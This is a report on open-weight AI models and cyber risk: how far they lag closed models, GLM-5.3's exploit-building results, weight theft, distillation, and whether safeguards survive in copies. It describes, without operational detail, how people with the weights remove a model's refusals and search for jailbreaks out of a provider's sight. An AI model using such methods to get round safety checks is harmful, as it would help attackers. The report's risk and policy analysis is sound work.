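| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, in Kumari | September | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability | 3 months |

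CAISI and Barry assessed the same model, so two or three months of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Developers can also tune a model to do well on familiar tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. The newsletter Interconnects similarly found that open-weight models were very far behind on a few unusual tests and less reliable in long sessions. The shorter estimates may therefore understate the lag, but a defender setting a deadline for repairs should probably plan around them anyway.

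All these figures are measured from the day a closed model became available. Developers also have stronger, unreleased models, and some of those found the cryptographic weaknesses. An open-weight model that can find the same weaknesses may be more than three months away, and outsiders can't measure how much more.

The best open-weight models are also hard to run. Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips. On the general index Mozilla used, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. A criminal with one server is further behind than the table shows, though anyone with money can rent more computing power easily enough.

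### GLM-5.3

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than three months later.

Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their tests on flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has commercial reasons to warn about a free competitor, but Kumari reports that Anthropic's findings on GLM-5.3's abilities broadly matched CAISI's.

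GLM-5.3 was still well behind newer closed models. In Z.ai's own test, reported by Baptista and Chen, it completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could finish three of 13 simulated attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had finished nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

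Because of the risk, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company admitted it could not control what people did with the weights after their release. The delay was about as long as open-source maintainers took, on average, to patch a single serious flaw that Anthropic had reported.

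Z.ai can't recall the weights if GLM-5.3 proves more dangerous than its tests showed.

Testing a model before release can't rule out that later training will bring out abilities the tests didn't find. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore already had much of what went into a model far better at hacking. Z.ai calls the new ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, though Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks.

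The release of GLM-5.3 has also made slow patching riskier. Mozilla's fixes for Firefox can appear in public code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment from October in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed model's provider could try to block that work. Because GLM-5.3 is freely available, the remedy is for Mozilla to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

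### Weight theft and RAND's security levels

A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) identified 38 ways attackers might steal model weights, from simple deception of employees to a military takeover, and estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed with each one. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs the model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance.

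RAND also set out five security levels, each designed to stop a stronger attacker than the last. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop organised criminals and many insiders. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of capable states, and level 5 their highest-priority operations. Some of the measures for level 5 did not exist yet. But RAND thought developers could take several useful steps within a year, none of them widespread at the time, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and paying outsiders to try to steal them.

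Two and a half years later, on December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or slightly below. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two unnamed people and says Reuters could not verify it. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that neither was "even fully" at level 3. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state hackers. Anthropic said that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level either.

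The reports contain no evidence that anyone has stolen either company's models. That is only partly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may not notice the theft.

Better protection would slow the companies down, because they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees work with sensitive material. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of staff to security work, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools.

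Even a willing company may not be able to reach level 5 soon. Arnold (2025) pointed out in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. Anne Neuberger, a former senior NSA official, thinks the companies should be required to do more. That seems right, because a company that delays its model to secure it loses sales to any competitor that doesn't. The government would have to help, since it knows far more than the companies about what foreign spies can do.

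Theft usually spreads a model less widely than release does. A spy agency that stole Mythos 5 would have strong reason to keep it to itself, so criminals and most other governments still wouldn't have it. But that would depend on the agency's own security. The NSA, for example, failed to protect a hacking tool that was later used to spread WannaCry.

### Distillation

Distillation requires only a large number of the model's answers, not its weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model against the terms of service, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) identifies as the companies' target.

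Anthropic made the most detailed public allegation in February 2026, when it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms.

If the allegation is accurate, the companies collected answers on a large scale, but this doesn't show how much those answers contributed to their models. At 1,000 tokens each, 16 million answers come to 16 billion tokens, while pre-training uses trillions. That is too little to build a frontier model from alone, though it might be very useful in post-training. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* treats the charges as unproven, although the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, already regards Chinese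 distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Supporters of open models worry that rules based on his view would also restrict models whose developers copied nothing.

A new model trained only on answers collected from another model gets none of the original's classifiers or monitoring, and it learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its developer trains it to. The original's safeguards can still have some effect, because a classifier that blocks an answer about a pathogen also keeps that answer out of the new model's training data. Limits on outward data flow don't prevent this kind of copying, since customers are supposed to receive the answers.

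A copied model may outperform the original. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test with ten hacking scenarios, including a flaw that let attackers take over accounts at a large American bank. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which Z.ai had allegedly distilled to make it. Epoch AI's data show that GLM-5.1 came out only two months after Opus 4.6. This is one test by one group. If the allegation is true, though, distillation helped Z.ai catch up with the original and then pass it. Even if it is false, Anthropic had lost its exclusive hold on the ability, because Z.ai developed it without copying.

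### Can a safeguard survive in a copy?

People who have a model's weights can usually remove its refusals without damaging much else. Kumari reports that when Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 this way, its refusal rate fell from more than 90% to 2–3% on two of three sets of harmful requests, and its general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Other people published altered versions within days of the model's release.

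Filtering the training data is a promising alternative. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pre-training data of models with about seven billion parameters. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering also worked well when combined with some safeguards added after pre-training.

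Those 300 million tokens equal perhaps 30,000 scientific papers. Training a model of that size on them would take very roughly nine hours on one high-end chip, so a lack of computing power would not stop anybody. The hard part would be finding and preparing the right text, which could defeat an amateur but is unlikely to stop a state with its own biologists.

Filtering has other limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the question or let them search for it. Filtering may also be much less useful against hacking. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, and a developer would struggle to sell a coding model after filtering out programming. *Deep Ignorance* concludes that the risks of an open-weight model depend partly on the resources and aims of people its developer can't control.

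### The case for open weights

Researchers can examine an open-weight model's internals, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". However, none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla counted came with a full account of the training data.

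Defenders also benefit from open-weight models. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in it suffered. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Open-weight models are also often cheaper than closed ones, for attackers as well as defenders. In AISI's simulated network attack, a long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made much less progress.

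The political argument is that a few companies shouldn't decide who may use the most capable models. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out that when Anthropic retired two Claude models in June, customers who had built products on them had to switch. Nobody could have forced a company running its own copy to do so. The White House adviser David Sacks has warned that rules against open models might mainly protect the largest developers from competition. OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit from such rules, but that doesn't make their safety argument wrong.

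For most models, the case for releasing the weights is strong because attackers can already get similar help elsewhere. It is weakest when release would give everyone a dangerous ability that only vetted users had before. Even then, delaying release by several months would preserve most of the benefits, since researchers and small companies would still get the model. Z.ai's delay was a sensible precedent, but it was too short for defenders to make much use of it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts that delay with the permanent vetting that OpenAI and Anthropic require.

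Governments have less influence over the decision to publish model weights than they have over closed models. Open-weight models reportedly fall outside the US review, and a US rule could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China.

### Can a developer enforce a licence on a downloaded model?

Most licences on open-weight models now contain no safety conditions to enforce. Google's Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 all use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model. Meta's Llama is the main exception. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes Z.ai's terms as close to the similarly permissive MIT licence, apart from a clause that applies above a $10 billion threshold.

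That clause is probably easier to enforce than a ban on cyberattacks would be. Companies that large have lawyers and known addresses, and people notice what they sell. To enforce a ban on cyberattacks, a developer would have to discover that an attacker had used its model, identify the attacker and find a court with authority over them. Someone already committing a serious crime also has little reason to fear a claim for breach of licence.

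It is also unsettled whether copyright covers weights, and even a developer that wins its case can't recover every copy. The developer would have more success asking large hosting sites to take down altered versions, which would make them harder for casual users to find.

### What can stay exclusive

Copyable weights weaken exclusive control more for some kinds of findings than for others. Keeping a jailbreak secret protects an open-weight model much less than a closed one, because an attacker with the weights can remove the model's refusals instead. Companies that offer the model as a service still need to know about the jailbreak, since they can add a classifier to block it. People can also use their own copy of an open model to search for jailbreaks that might work on closed models, without any provider seeing the search.

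A training method is easier to keep secret than model weights. The weights contain the result of training but don't show how the developer achieved it, so a company can give away a model without disclosing the method. It may still lose exclusive control of the method when employees leave or others work it out.

Recent experience suggests that a dangerous ability stays exclusive to closed models for three to seven months after their release. After that, the group that might rediscover a withheld finding could grow from a handful of laboratories to thousands of users. If 1,000 users searched independently, each with a 0.1% chance of success per month, the finding would have about a 37% chance of staying secret for one month and a 5% chance of staying secret for three.
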